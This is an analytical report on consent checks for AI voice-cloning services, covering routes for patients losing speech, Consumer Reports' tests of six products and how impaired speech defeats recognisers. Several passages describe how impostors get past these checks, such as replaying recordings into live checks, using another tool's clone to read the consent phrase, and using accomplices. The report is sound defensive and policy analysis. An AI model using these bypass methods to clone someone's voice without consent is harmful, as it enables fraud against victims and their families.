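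An automatic consent check might have stopped her from cloning her voice, just as a ban would. Apple's tool had already failed to make a voice from her impaired speech, and software could easily have failed to match a live reading to her old speeches. So a member of staff needs to decide on exceptions for people like her. This is practical for public figures because the list has only hundreds of names, and most of those people have an office or an agent whom the provider can call back on a published number. Once it has confirmed the request, the provider could unlock the voice for one account and keep blocking it for everyone else.

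This makes Microsoft's rule look too strict for an official's everyday speech, though it is easier to defend during a campaign. Wexton was not seeking re-election, but if she had been, the same clone could have made thousands of calls to voters who didn't know that she or an aide had typed the words. OpenAI's distinction between accessibility and mass campaign messages would handle this better than a ban on the voice, because she could use the clone in a debate but not for the calls.

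## Voice banks and special routes for people losing their speech

Jennifer Wexton had more than an hour of recorded speeches and a company that offered to help, but few people who lose their speech have either. According to *Voice banking and message banking* (2026), a guide from the British charity the MND Association, motor neurone disease can weaken the tongue, lips, soft palate, vocal cords and chest, making speech faint, slurred or unclear. This is called dysarthria. Strokes, multiple sclerosis and cerebral palsy can cause it too, and some people with throat cancer lose their voice box to surgery.

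About 300,000 people worldwide have ALS or another form of MND, and up to 95% of them will lose the ability to speak, according to Winsome Marketing. These figures are rough, since they come from a marketing agency's blog, but Elizabeth Ehrensing, a speech therapist in New Orleans quoted by the Muscular Dystrophy Association, also finds that most of her clinic's ALS patients eventually stop speaking. Across all conditions, more than half a million English speakers could benefit from a personalised synthetic voice, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Linguistics & English Language Professor part of project rebuilding people's lost voices*. The university has an interest here because its researchers founded a company that makes such voices.

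Patients with ALS live two to five years on average after diagnosis, and nobody can predict how long they will be able to speak. Boston Children's Hospital's *Voice Preservation* says that people with the same diagnosis decline at different rates and with different symptoms. A stroke or an operation can leave someone unable to speak within a day.

### Speaking through a device

People who can no longer speak clearly can type a message, or pick out letters with an eye tracker, and have a phone, tablet or dedicated device read it aloud. These devices come with standard voices, which are clear but can leave users feeling that they have lost part of their identity. A synthetic copy of the user's own voice can replace the standard one, but it doesn't restore normal conversation because the user still has to compose every sentence. The MND Association advises professionals to set realistic expectations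 about this.

Voice banking differs from message banking, in which people record particular phrases and later play them back unchanged. Message banking suits things that depend on tone, such as a laugh, "I love you", or a call to the dog. It needs no cloning, so it raises no question about consent. But it can only repeat what the person recorded, whereas a banked voice can say anything.

### While speech is still clear

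In traditional voice banking, the person reads a set list of sentences containing all the sounds needed for speech, and the provider builds a synthetic voice from the recordings. This used to be hard work. ModelTalker, from an American children's health research laboratory, needs 1,600 to 3,200 sentences. East Kent Hospitals, part of England's National Health Service, put the average recording time at about three months, spread over many sessions. Ehrensing reports that patients who decline often say they would rather spend the time travelling with their family.

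Later services need much less recording. Acapela, a speech technology company, cut the requirement for its My-Own-Voice service from 350 phrases to 50, according to Acapela Group's *Voice banking in 50 sentences*. The MND Association, a charity, estimates in its October 2025 comparison chart, *Voice banking services*, that recording the 50 phrases takes 8 to 10 minutes.

The chart also lists 150 phrases for Apple's Personal Voice, a feature of its phones, tablets and computers, but 9to5Mac reports that iOS 26 reduced the number to ten. Apple chooses the phrases at random, and the device then makes the voice in under a minute.

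Requiring a set list of sentences also protects people from having their voices cloned without consent, although the makers probably chose the list for its coverage of speech sounds. A fraudster may have hours of a victim's interviews but is unlikely to have a recording of the victim reading Acapela's 50 phrases. Apple's random phrases are even harder to find in old recordings. As with Hugging Face's consent gate, the voice is cloned from the same recording used for the check, so nobody has to confirm that two recordings have the same speaker.

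ElevenLabs doesn't require a set script. People record themselves talking or reading a book, or upload old recordings, and then have to show in a separate step that the voice is theirs. This freer style of recording lets the clone pick up a person's conversational intonation, whereas traditional banked voices tend to sound flatter.

### When speech has already changed

A voice bank made from slurred speech produces a slurred synthetic voice. The MND Association therefore urges people to record early, and one patient quoted in its guide wanted "more emphasis" on starting immediately after diagnosis.

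For people who start after their speech has begun to slur, SpeakUnique, which grew out of the Edinburgh research, sells a "voice repair" service that removes some of the slurring by blending in other voices. East Kent Hospitals recommends this service for mild to moderate dysarthria, and a voice designed largely from donors' speech for severe dysarthria. Apple lets people who struggle with full sentences read three-word phrases instead.

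TalkLink's *How to make an ElevenLabs professional voice clone* (2026), a guide from a New Zealand communication charity, suggests that people who can manage only single words or short sentences copy and paste the same audio until the file reaches ten minutes. This meets the length requirement but adds no new speech, so the clone's pronunciation of sounds missing from the clip is still a guess.

Anyone with clear older recordings can use those instead. The difficulty then moves to the consent check, which their present voice may fail.

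### When only old recordings are left

Sarah Ezekiel, a British woman with motor neurone disease (MND), had been without her natural voice for 25 years when the communication company Smartbox asked her for an hour of old audio. According to The Sun Malaysia's *AI restores UK woman's original voice after 25 years of silence*, she could find only eight seconds, in a muffled home video from the 1990s with a television on in the background. ElevenLabs' software made a voice for her from that clip. Her children grew up without hearing her natural speech, so they had little to compare the new voice with.

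Ezekiel's result may be unusually good. MND Australia's *Voice and message banking* (2026) warns that voices made from old recordings vary and may not sound like the person. In ElevenLabs' *Impact Voice Lab*, volunteers clean up such recordings, some decades old, before the company clones the voice. SpeakUnique accepts as little as two minutes of existing audio. Its design service can also use phrases people recorded earlier for message banking or Apple's Personal Voice, according to assistive.co.nz.

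People who have no usable recording, or who have never been able to speak, can use a donor's voice, often that of a relative with a similar accent. SpeakUnique can also blend two donors into a voice that sounds like neither. Nemours' Speech Research Laboratory, the home of ModelTalker, sells ready-made donated voices for $10. Donors know they are taking part because they record the speech themselves, but the MND Association suggests talking to close family first, since a partner may feel differently about hearing somebody else's voice.

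### The programmes' terms

| Programme | New recording needed | Old recordings | Price | Where the voice is kept | Proof of identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTalker | 1,600–3,200 sentences | None described | $100, charged at download | On the user's devices | None described |
| Acapela My-Own-Voice | 50 phrases | Accepted | €99 a year or €999 outright | On the user's devices | None described |
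| SpeakUnique | 125 sentences | Accepted, from 2 minutes | £175–£300 | On the user's devices, with a copy at the company | None described |
| Apple Personal Voice | 10 phrases | None described | Free | On the user's devices, with an optional encrypted copy in iCloud | Device password |
| ElevenLabs Impact Program | At least 10–30 minutes of any speech | Accepted | Free with proof of diagnosis | With ElevenLabs, online | Live reading, or identity document, medical evidence and consent form |

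The minimum amount of audio ElevenLabs needs for a professional clone is uncertain because its partners disagree. TalkLink and the MND Association ask for 10 minutes. The Scott-Morgan Foundation, another partner charity, asks for 30 in its *ElevenLabs Voice Cloning FAQs*, which matches ElevenLabs' general guide.

"None described" doesn't necessarily mean that a company makes no checks. The MND Association's charts compare price, languages and compatible devices but have no column for proof of identity. Checks matter most for SpeakUnique and Acapela, because they accept existing audio and so lose the protection of having the speaker read a set list of sentences.

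Apple's *Create a Personal Voice on Mac* limits users to their own voice and to "personal, noncommercial use", and requires them to enter the computer's password to start. The password shows only that the user can unlock the computer, so it doesn't verify whose voice the computer is recording.

Charities pay many of the fees. The MND Association funds voices from ModelTalker, Acapela and SpeakUnique. Since July 2026, Acapela's service has also been free to owners of most dedicated Tobii Dynavox devices, according to the manufacturer's *Acapela My-Own-Voice now included at no additional cost with qualifying TD Devices* (2026). Ataxia UK's *Voice Banking* describes a scheme that pays SpeakUnique when the person needs the voice, and only with a health professional's support. A clinician may therefore already be vouching for the patient, although this requirement is meant to protect the charity's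 money.

Where a voice is stored affects its reliability, its privacy and the provider's ability to detect misuse. An ElevenLabs voice can't speak new sentences when the internet connection fails, which could be frightening for someone trying to call for help. Bridging Voice, an American ALS charity, recommends having both a banked voice and a clone for this reason. ElevenLabs can scan text and trace audio, which helps prevent fraud, but a patient's private conversations then pass through the company's servers. A voice stored on an iPad avoids this, but the provider can't detect misuse if someone else uses the iPad.

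### Applying to ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs began giving free licences to people with ALS and MND in August 2024, according to the Irish Motor Neurone Disease Association's *Information on Voice Cloning for Healthcare Professionals only*. Patients first had to get a code from a partner charity. An earlier edition of the MND Association's *Voice banking services* shows that they also had to enter bank card details, though ElevenLabs didn't charge the card.

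ElevenLabs' *Expanding access* explains that in October 2025 the company moved applications to its own website and dropped the codes and the card. Speech therapists and other clinicians can also apply for their own one-year licence so they can guide patients through the process. Approved patients get five years, which ElevenLabs can extend, though the company now advertises "free, lifetime access". The difference is small for most people with ALS, but a 20-year-old with cerebral palsy would need several extensions.

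TalkLink's guide sets out the steps for New Zealand. The patient opens an account without choosing a paid plan, selects the Impact Program, and picks TalkLink from a list of charities. She then uses the account's email address to send TalkLink a letter proving her diagnosis. Once TalkLink has processed the request, ElevenLabs upgrades the account, and she can upload or record audio for a professional clone. In the United States, Bridging Voice serves people with ALS and promises an answer within three days.

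Someone approved for the free licence must still show that the voice is theirs. If they can still speak, they read a phrase aloud like any other customer. If they fail, or their voice has changed since the recordings, they request manual verification and upload a passport or driving licence, evidence of their condition, and a signed ElevenLabs consent form. Bridging Voice tells people who no longer speak that they must take this route. The Scott-Morgan Foundation advises making the clone early, partly to avoid these extra steps.

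In the last step, the patient connects the clone to her device by creating an access key on the website and pasting it into her communication software. Anyone who copies the key could generate speech in her voice, so it needs the same protection as a password. TalkLink's instructions limit the key to producing speech and reading basic account information.

### What replaces the live reading

A live reading ties the person at the microphone to the voice in the sample. For someone who can't pass the reading, a passport establishes their name, medical evidence shows why they can't pass it, and a form records their consent. None of these documents shows that the voice in the old recordings is theirs, so someone with a genuine diagnosis and passport could still upload another person's voice.

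The charity, TalkLink, doesn't check that the recorded voice is the applicant's either. It confirms from a letter that she has a qualifying illness, and may never have met her or heard her speak. ElevenLabs' staff have to judge whether the voice is hers, and the company hasn't published how they do that. A home video would help, because staff could compare the face on screen with the passport photo. A speech therapist who knew the patient before her speech changed could also listen to the clip and confirm that it is her, but none of the published instructions ask for this.

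In its Voice Engine pilot, OpenAI worked through Lifespan, a non-profit health system linked to Brown University's medical school, which offered cloned voices to patients whose speech had suffered from cancer or neurological disease. One patient, Alexis "Lexi" Bogan, needed a breathing tube for a month after surgeons removed a tumour from the back of her brain. According to Government Technology's *Can AI give someone back their voice when they lose it?*, months of rehabilitation brought back some of her speech, but people could hear her only in a quiet room.

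Bogan, then 21, found a cooking demonstration she had filmed for a school project at 15. Her doctors needed only 15 seconds of good audio from it. The evidence of consent was much better than uploaded documents could provide, because Bogan agreed to the pilot herself and chose the clip, and doctors who knew her ran the software.

One of the doctors, Fatima Mirza, acknowledged the risks but said "we can't forget about the patient and the social good", according to Telangana Today. The arrangement excluded patients whose hospitals weren't partners, even if they had the same tumour as Bogan and an equally good video. OpenAI hasn't said how many people the pilot served, so Bogan's case shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how well it would work for hundreds of patients.

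### How many people have used these routes

ElevenLabs is the only provider that has published a total. Noel's *Watch the 11 Voices Docuseries*, a company post about films of eleven users, puts it at approximately 7,000 people, as does the press release for the films' premiere, KBEW 98 Country's *ElevenLabs debuts '11 Voices' docuseries at SXSW*. That is 0.7% of the company's goal of a million people. Bridging Voice has helped "thousands" of people with ALS get licences since 2024, so Americans with ALS probably make up a large part of the total.

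Noel counted 25 partner charities and communication-aid organisations across Africa, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the United States. The figure of over 2,500 organisations on the programme's page also covers education and culture, including a martial arts club in Mauritius and an audio tour of a covered bridge.

ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have published how many of the 7,000 passed the live reading, how many went through manual verification, or how many it refused. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether manual verification is a careful review or a formality.

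### Why make an exception

A provider that required a live reading from everyone would turn away the people who need a clone most. An author who fails the check can try again or hire a narrator, but someone who can no longer speak will never pass and would have to use a voice that isn't hers for the rest of her life. KFF Health News describes a cancer patient named Sotinsky, who started recording herself after seeing her orthodontist's expression. Her daughter said the clone was "crazy similar" and that her mother "got her sass back".

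Patients can also usually show that their request is genuine in ways other customers can't. They have medical records, a therapist, and often relatives who remember the voice. A company that has the resources to review a will from an author's estate can review this evidence too.

Bridging Voice values the free licence at $1,200 a year, which is a lot for a household that may have lost an income to the illness.

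### Could someone abuse the route?

A stranger running phone scams would gain little from posing as a patient. He would have to forge a medical letter and an identity document, persuade a charity and wait for approval, whereas an instant clone costs $6 and usually requires only his word. If providers started demanding a live reading for instant clones, though, manual verification might become the easiest way to clone a voice from a stolen recording, and the charities and ElevenLabs' reviewers would need to be ready for better forgeries.

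A dishonest relative or carer is more worrying. He may already have the patient's real passport, hospital letters and family videos. He could have her voice cloned without telling her, then use the clone to ring her bank or her sister. Many people with advanced ALS can't use their hands, so someone else may have to complete the consent form. A reviewer would then find it hard to tell from the form whether the patient had agreed.

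A short video call would be a better test. With her therapist in the room, the patient could answer a few questions with her eye tracker or by nodding, which would show that she is present and willing. The calls would take staff time, but at 7,000 people in about two years they would be manageable, even if every patient needed one. Someone who knew her voice would still have to confirm that the old recordings are hers.

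### Charities as gatekeepers

ElevenLabs describes the programme as open to anyone with permanent voice loss, whatever the diagnosis. In practice, applicants have to find a partner that covers their country and illness. TalkLink's *Eleven Labs* (2025) restricts the programme to New Zealand residents over 18 with one of seven conditions, including MND, stroke and head and neck cancer. Cerebral palsy isn't on the list, although ElevenLabs names it as a qualifying condition. Bridging Voice covers only people with ALS in the United States.

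Charities are useful partners because they know the diseases, they can help with microphones and software, and patients may be more willing to send them a medical letter than to send one to a technology company. A local charity is also more likely than ElevenLabs to recognise a suspicious letter. But a small charity has limited staff and no obvious reason to take on illnesses outside its purpose, so a person with a rare condition in a country without a partner can meet every medical criterion and still have nobody to apply to. ElevenLabs invites organisations to represent missing regions and diagnoses, which suggests it knows about the gaps.

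The requirement for a diagnosis also makes it harder to follow the advice to record early. Sotinsky's doctors took nearly a year to find her cancer, and during that time she could not have produced the required letter. Someone in her position can still record with Apple or a voice bank without waiting for a diagnosis. She can also save clear recordings of herself, ideally on video so that her face is visible if she later needs manual verification. ElevenLabs could largely fix this problem by accepting a letter from any registered speech therapist that describes the patient's symptoms, and asking for the formal diagnosis later.

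## How well consent checks stop impostors

People losing their speech often cannot pass a live reading, and providers have to spend staff time on exceptions for them. Requiring a reading from everyone else makes sense only if it stops a good share of impostors, and few outsiders have tested whether it does. The best-known attempt is Consumer Reports' March 2025 assessment of six cloning products: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify.

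### The Consumer Reports assessment

Consumer Reports picked free or low-cost products with different safeguards against misuse. Its researchers then tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available recordings, as Justin Brookman, the organisation's director of technology policy, told senators in *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025). They also read each company's privacy policy and asked the company about its safeguards, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

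Four of the six products, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, cloned the voice easily. They asked users only to tick a box or make a similar statement confirming that they had the legal right to copy the voice, and used no technical means to check this.

Resemble AI was slightly harder to fool. It required audio recorded in real time for a first clone, but NBC Miami reports that the researchers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. The resulting clone was not "compelling", according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Re-recording sound from a loudspeaker loses detail and adds the sound of the room, which may be why. If so, the poor sample protected the colleague better than the check did. Poor audio is unreliable protection, since ElevenLabs has since made a voice for Sarah Ezekiel from eight muffled seconds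 of home video.

This result is hard to reconcile with Resemble AI's Senate testimony 11 months earlier. Ahmed (2024) testified that customers must record a consent clip in the voice they want to clone, and that the company blocks them if the clip doesn't match their other recordings. But in the Consumer Reports test, both voices would have been the colleague's, so they would have matched. The check would have helped only if the software also required particular words. Brookman describes Resemble AI as requiring a specific phrase, whereas the news reports mention only live recording. Perhaps the phrase didn't apply to a customer's first clone, or the software didn't check the words.

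Descript did best. It made the customer record themselves reading out a consent statement, which the colleague's public recordings were very unlikely to contain. However, Consumer Reports noted that a customer could get past the check by generating the statement with a different cloning tool, though its researchers don't appear to have tried this. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had already got past Descript's check in its 2024 test on politicians' voices.

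Consumer Reports tested one person's voice and chose the products to show a range of practices, so "four out of six" is not an estimate for the whole market. For the four products that relied on a ticked box, one successful clone is almost all the evidence we need, because the box works the same way for everyone. A single attempt is much weaker evidence about Resemble AI and Descript, whose software might reject some voices and accept others.

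### Accounts, prices and replies

Consumer Reports also found that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name, an email address or both from customers. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom voice and Resemble AI $1, so those two would also have had payment details.

Descript, which had the best consent check, knew very little about anyone who got past it. ElevenLabs had no consent check but could link a clone to a payment card. Consumer Reports recommended that companies ask the speaker to read a unique script and also collect the customer's name, email and card details. It also suggested that companies consider supervising the cloning themselves instead of offering a do-it-yourself tool.

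Consumer Reports sent the companies questions in November 2024, and several defended their practices, according to Thomas Claburn of The Register. Speechify did not answer, as the Consumer Federation of America later noted in its complaint. After publication, five of the six companies did not immediately respond to The Register. The exception was Resemble AI, whose spokesperson told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against deepfakes and impersonation.

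Consumer Reports found that PlayHT and Speechify both suggested pranks as a use for their voices in their marketing. Speechify told readers that pretending to be someone else was the best way to prank their friends.

### The six products since March 2025

PlayHT no longer exists. Meta bought the company in July 2025 (Ha, 2025, *Meta acquires voice startup Play AI*). *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, which its competitor ElevenLabs wrote to attract PlayHT's old customers, says PlayHT's developer service shut down on 31 December 2025 and users lost their voice clones. The closure removed clones that had never required more than a ticked consent box, whereas Speechify has let its customers keep theirs.

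Speechify Studio asked users to read a script but didn't check the words, and in 2026 it also accepted a pre-recorded clip that the Consumer Federation of America played into it. Users could enter any name for the speaker, so one person could make dozens of clones under different names. Speechify's new spoken phrase should prevent this in the developer service, but the company has not announced the same change for Studio.

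Descript now lets customers either record the consent statement in the program or upload a recording of it. The upload option is for people making a clone for someone else or for someone who can't record directly. An audiobook publisher can have a narrator in another city send the file, but an uploaded file gives Descript less evidence than a live recording that the speaker is taking part at the time. The statement must be in English, even if the clone will speak another language.

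Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, are suing Lovo, alleging that the company itself made and sold clones of their voices. A New York federal court issued a decision in the case in July 2025, according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025). A consent check on customers offers no protection if the provider copies a voice without permission. Lovo has announced no obvious change to its consent step.

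| Product | Proof of consent in March 2025 | Price of a clone then | Account details then | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User's statement | $5 | Payment details too | User's statement for most instant clones |
| Speechify | User's statement | Free | Name, email or both | Spoken phrase for developers, Studio unclear |
| PlayHT | User's statement | Free | Name, email or both | Closed |
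| Lovo | User's statement | Free | Name, email or both | No known change |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | $1 | Payment details too | No known change |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Free | Name, email or both | Also accepts an uploaded statement |

### Recordings played back

Resemble AI's consent check in 2025 and Speechify's in 2026 both asked for live speech, but neither could tell a person from a loudspeaker.

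A fresh challenge phrase is the simplest defence against old recordings, because they won't contain it. The provider's software has to check the words, but it doesn't need to work out whether they came from a mouth or a loudspeaker. However, an impostor can still trick the victim into reading the phrase, and a correct reading doesn't show that a human produced it.

### Consent recordings that are themselves synthetic

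Someone who already has a clone of the victim's voice can use it to read any phrase the provider picks. This makes a random phrase a much weaker obstacle, and the provider has to rely on its speaker matching and any test it runs for synthetic speech.

Speaker matching is poorly suited to stopping impostors who use cloned speech, because cloning models are built to sound like the same person. Clones made with Alania-2, the Turkish model that Saygili and colleagues describe, scored on average well above their consent check's threshold of 0.45, even when made from only 5 seconds of speech. Most individual clones would probably pass, though the average doesn't show how many.

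Alania-2's training data also suggests that synthetic speech can pass the consent check's voice comparison. About 90% of the audio is synthetic, and the team kept a clip only if it sounded enough like the voice it was copying. For most clips, the minimum score was 0.45, the same as for the consent check. If the training filter and the consent check use the same matching software, the team has thousands of hours of synthetic speech that the voice comparison would accept as genuine.

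The one exception was Turkish speech cloned from an English recording, where Alania-2's average similarity was 0.41, just below the threshold. But a larger model that the team trained on the same data scored 0.64 on that task, so a provider can't count on any particular weakness in clones lasting long.

Raising the threshold would help less against clones than against human impostors. The team's professional clones scored even higher than its instant ones, and a threshold high enough to reject most of them would probably reject many real people too.

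PatientDesk AI's refusal to voice pending challenge sentences barely affects honest customers, who have no reason to generate a random sentence the company has just written. But the refusal applies only to the company's own service, so an impostor could still generate the sentence with another one.

Providers could extend the idea by sharing their pending consent phrases, so ElevenLabs would refuse to voice a sentence Speechify had just issued. None appears to do this. They could also check consent recordings for each other's watermarks, which would be easier now that ElevenLabs marks much of its audio. Neither measure would affect someone running an open-weight model at home.

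How well a strict provider's consent check stops impostors depends partly on how lax other providers are. Descript's spoken consent statement was less effective in March 2025 because impostors could instead use four other companies that would clone a voice for anyone who ticked a box.

### Detecting cloned speech

The remaining defence is software that estimates whether a recording is synthetic. It is trained on real and generated speech to detect traces that a model leaves in the sound, so it generally does worse on audio from models missing from its training data and on audio altered by noise or compression.

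ElevenLabs' old classifier, which catches 80% of unmodified files from the company's own models, missed a phone recording of the fake Biden robocall until Pindrop cleaned the audio. Pindrop also compared the call with samples from many speech systems. This method works best if the collection already includes the system that generated the call, and developers keep releasing new systems.

Suppose a provider added a detector of this quality to its consent check. A synthetic reading would pass only if the speech recogniser heard the right words, the voice comparison accepted it and the detector missed it. If the chances of these are w, v and m, and they are independent, then:

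chance of passing = w × v × m

With w = 0.95 and v = 0.9, a synthetic reading would pass about 86% of the time without a detector. A detector that misses one fake in five (m = 0.2) would reduce this to about 17%. But if the provider allows five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.829^5, or about 61%. The real figure would be lower if the detector caught the same flaw in every attempt, and higher if the clone came from a model the detector had not been trained on, because m would be larger.

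ElevenLabs also reports that 99% of the files the classifier attributes to the company really came from there, but this figure would be lower in practice too. If ElevenLabs measured it on equal numbers of real and synthetic files, the classifier wrongly flags about 0.8% of the real ones. Given 10,000 consent readings, of which 100 are fake, it would catch 80 of the fakes and also flag about 80 honest speakers, so about half the people it flagged would be innocent. A provider could let flagged speakers try again, but that would give impostors another attempt too.

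These calculations use figures from a tool built for a different purpose. None of the providers has published how often its consent check catches synthetic readings, either from its own model or from one its detector wasn't trained on. NBC Miami reports that detection software often struggles to tell real voices from synthetic ones, but gives no rate.

Human reviewers might not add much protection. Rahul Sood, Pindrop's chief product officer, told Axios that the human ear can no longer tell the difference between real and cloned voices. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the listeners Barrington and colleagues tested did somewhat better than guessing. Their accuracy was still too low to be much of a safeguard, and newer clones are probably harder to spot.

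### When the speaker is in on it

An accomplice who agrees to have his voice cloned can pass every consent check honestly. His voice is useful to a fraudster only if the victim doesn't need to recognise it, and in that case the ready-made voices that most services offer would work just as well.

An accomplice who sounds like the target is harder to stop. A brother might pass the check by reading the consent phrase in place of a sibling whose recordings he has uploaded. Or someone with a similar voice might agree to have his own voice cloned and then pose as the target. The first case calls for a stricter voice-matching threshold. In the second, the check has worked as intended, and the provider's only options are to block the voice, if it has recordings of the target to compare it with, or to scan the text for signs of a scam.

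A provider can also make the accomplice easier to find by keeping his consent recording with a verified name and payment details, which would give police someone to interview. This should deter a person who lives in the victim's country and has a reputation to lose, but it would have much less effect on someone paid a small sum to read one sentence in a place where police are unlikely to look for him.

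### Promises and measurements

Several companies describe their checks as if they couldn't fail. Resemble AI's *Our Commitment to Consent* (2024), published six months before Consumer Reports got past the company's live-recording check, summed up the system as "No permission? No voice cloning." Speechify promises that under its new procedure, "permission relayed by someone else does not pass". xAI makes the boldest claim, telling customers in the announcement of its console tool that "you can't clone someone else's voice".

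xAI says that its passphrase check confirms "intent and presence", and together with the voice comparison it should stop most people who try to clone a stranger. But correct words in a matching voice don't prove that anyone is present, because a good clone could supply both. The announcement mentions no test for synthetic speech, although xAI may run one without advertising it.

Even a very good check could not justify saying that impostors "can't" get through. If a check lets through a share p of impostors, the chance that it stops n independent impostors in a row is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. A company that tried 300 impostors and stopped every one could be fairly confident only that fewer than 1% would succeed. To claim fewer than one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. Those attempts would also have to include synthetic readings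 from other companies' models, because a test on people speaking in their own voices would miss the main threat.

Saygili and colleagues are much more candid than the larger companies. They give their error rates, list the gaps in their controls, and claim only that nobody can pass the check with an instant clone from their own service. Their false acceptance rate is the only published measurement of any of these consent checks, but it comes from speakers who were not trying to fool the software. Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America did try, but made too few attempts to calculate a rate.

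Outside testers could fill much of this gap cheaply. They could recruit a few dozen volunteers who agree to be cloned, submit genuine readings, replayed recordings and synthetic readings to each service, and count how many of each it accepts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 240 tests with politicians' voices came closest to this in scale, but they did not compare different kinds of consent check.

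### Which tools impersonators used

A consent check that fails one time in five in a laboratory could still be useful if most fraudsters never try to beat it. Real impersonation cases could help test this, but public records rarely identify the cloning tool used.

Five known cases from 2024 to 2026 give some idea of how well consent checks stop impostors. Pindrop and ElevenLabs traced the fake Biden robocall to an ElevenLabs account. Brookman's testimony describes a fake clip from August 2024 in which Barack Obama seemed to regret that an attempt to kill Donald Trump had failed. A Maryland high school's athletic director reportedly cloned the principal's voice to fake racist and antisemitic remarks after the two had discussed the director's poor work. Someone impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio in 2025, which Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* cites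 as a threat to national security. A New York man went to prison for his scheme against three New Hampshire families.

Brookman, Consumer Reports and Senator Hassan, who described the New Hampshire scheme, name the software in only one of the five cases, the robocall. ElevenLabs relied on the user's word for instant clones at the time, so the magician had no consent check to defeat. Five famous cases are also a poor sample of ordinary fraud. In the robocall case, investigators had a recording, a reason to hurry, and a company with records of who had generated the audio.

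Brookman told senators that in the vast majority of the cases he described, scammers had used commercially available tools. His testimony doesn't establish this for voice cloning, because his cases also include fake reviews and pornographic images, and the only voice provider he identifies is ElevenLabs. It may still be true of voices, since using a website is easier than running a model, but home-made clones are also less likely to be traced.

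Victims can't help much either, because they can't know from a call which program made the voice, or whether any program did. Consumer Reports asked people in February 2024 whether they had received a call from a scammer imitating someone they knew, and hundreds responded. A member from Massachusetts with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence fell for a caller who sounded like his nephew and knew family details. A New York grandparent refused to believe the bank teller who called it a scam. Another grandparent recognized the scam because her grandson always calls her "Gramma Beth", although the voice "did sound exactly like him".

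Surveys also can't measure precisely how common voice-cloning scams are. In 2023 the security company McAfee surveyed 7,000 people in several countries, and 25% said they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice-cloning scam. Several respondents could know about the same victim, and few of them could have confirmed that AI was involved.

No publicly reported fraud appears to involve someone who got past a spoken consent check. This is weak evidence that the checks work, because investigators rarely find out how a fraudster made the voice, and because fraudsters may have used tools that had no check. Doing so was easy for most of the period, and often still is.

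## Whether the checks shut out people with impaired speech

The speech recogniser and speaker-matching model behind a consent check both learn mostly from healthy speech, so they can reject a genuine speaker whose illness has changed how she talks. This could affect many people with dysarthria. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) reports that the condition affects about 170 in every 100,000 people, which would be more than half a million in the United States.

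### Getting the words recognised

Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial speech recognisers in September 2025 on TORGO, a public collection of recorded speech. They used 732 recordings, each at least three words long, from five people with cerebral palsy and three with ALS. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On healthy speech, good recognisers have a rate below 5%.

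The last two columns of the table roughly estimate what those rates would mean for a 15-word consent phrase. They use the best service's error rate and assume that each word is equally likely to go wrong, independently of the others.

| Dysarthria | Speakers | Best service's error rate | Worst service's error rate | Chance that all 15 words are right | Chance of three errors or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
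| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% | 5% | 73% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% | Almost 0% | 1% |

A provider that requires every word to be correct, as OpenAI does, would therefore reject nearly everyone with moderate dysarthria on the first try. Allowing three mistakes would let most of them through but would barely help people with severe dysarthria.

The calculation is only a guide because real errors come in clusters, so one recording may be transcribed perfectly and the next as nonsense. Speakers with the same severity label also differ a lot. Averaged over the eight services, the error rate was 49% for one severe speaker and 78% for another. The labels come from TORGO rather than a standard clinical assessment, and two speakers are very few to represent all moderate dysarthria.

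For speakers with severe impairments, Deepgram's two recognisers sometimes returned no text, and GPT-4o sometimes produced text in another language. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe the English speech word for word cut its error rate on severely impaired speech from 60.1% to 52.9%, which is still far too high for checking a consent phrase.

The problem may start well before speech becomes severely impaired. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested models on 11,218 recordings that human raters had scored for severity from 1 (normal) to 7. Every model's accuracy fell most sharply between 2 and 3. Training a model to use extra context alongside the audio recovered 17% of the words it had missed because of a consonant, but Voxtral-Small made enough new mistakes to cancel out the gain.

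A consent check doesn't need a full transcript. The provider wrote the phrase, so its software could test whether the recording is closer to that phrase than to, say, 50 others it might have issued. This should be much easier than recognising slurred speech from scratch, and it would still reject an old clip of the speaker saying something else. None of the large providers describes doing this.

### Time and language

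Dysarthric speech is often slow. According to ElevenLabs' post introducing professional clones, speakers had 10 seconds to read the prompt, and someone who has to pause for breath every two or three words could easily need longer. Speechify accepts readings of up to 30 seconds, and PatientDesk AI's 15-minute limit is much easier to meet.

Reading can also be tiring. For *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification*, Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues (2024) recorded Dutch patients reading a 92-sentence story after mouth cancer surgery, and had to stop early with some who found it too difficult. A consent phrase is much shorter, but five attempts at it are still demanding for such patients. The extra attempts also help them less than they help a healthy speaker who stumbled, because a weak tongue tends to blur the same consonants every time.

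Some people also need help with the recording itself. In the MND Association's podcast episode *Preserving your voice* (2026), a woman describes her father, who has a banked voice but can no longer use his hands. Jen Benson, a speech therapist, explains that such people can work a device with their eyes, a head-mounted pointer or a small switch. A phrase that expires while someone is finding the record button with an eye tracker is an obstacle. Speechify's migration guide at least tells developers to request the phrase only once the speaker is ready.

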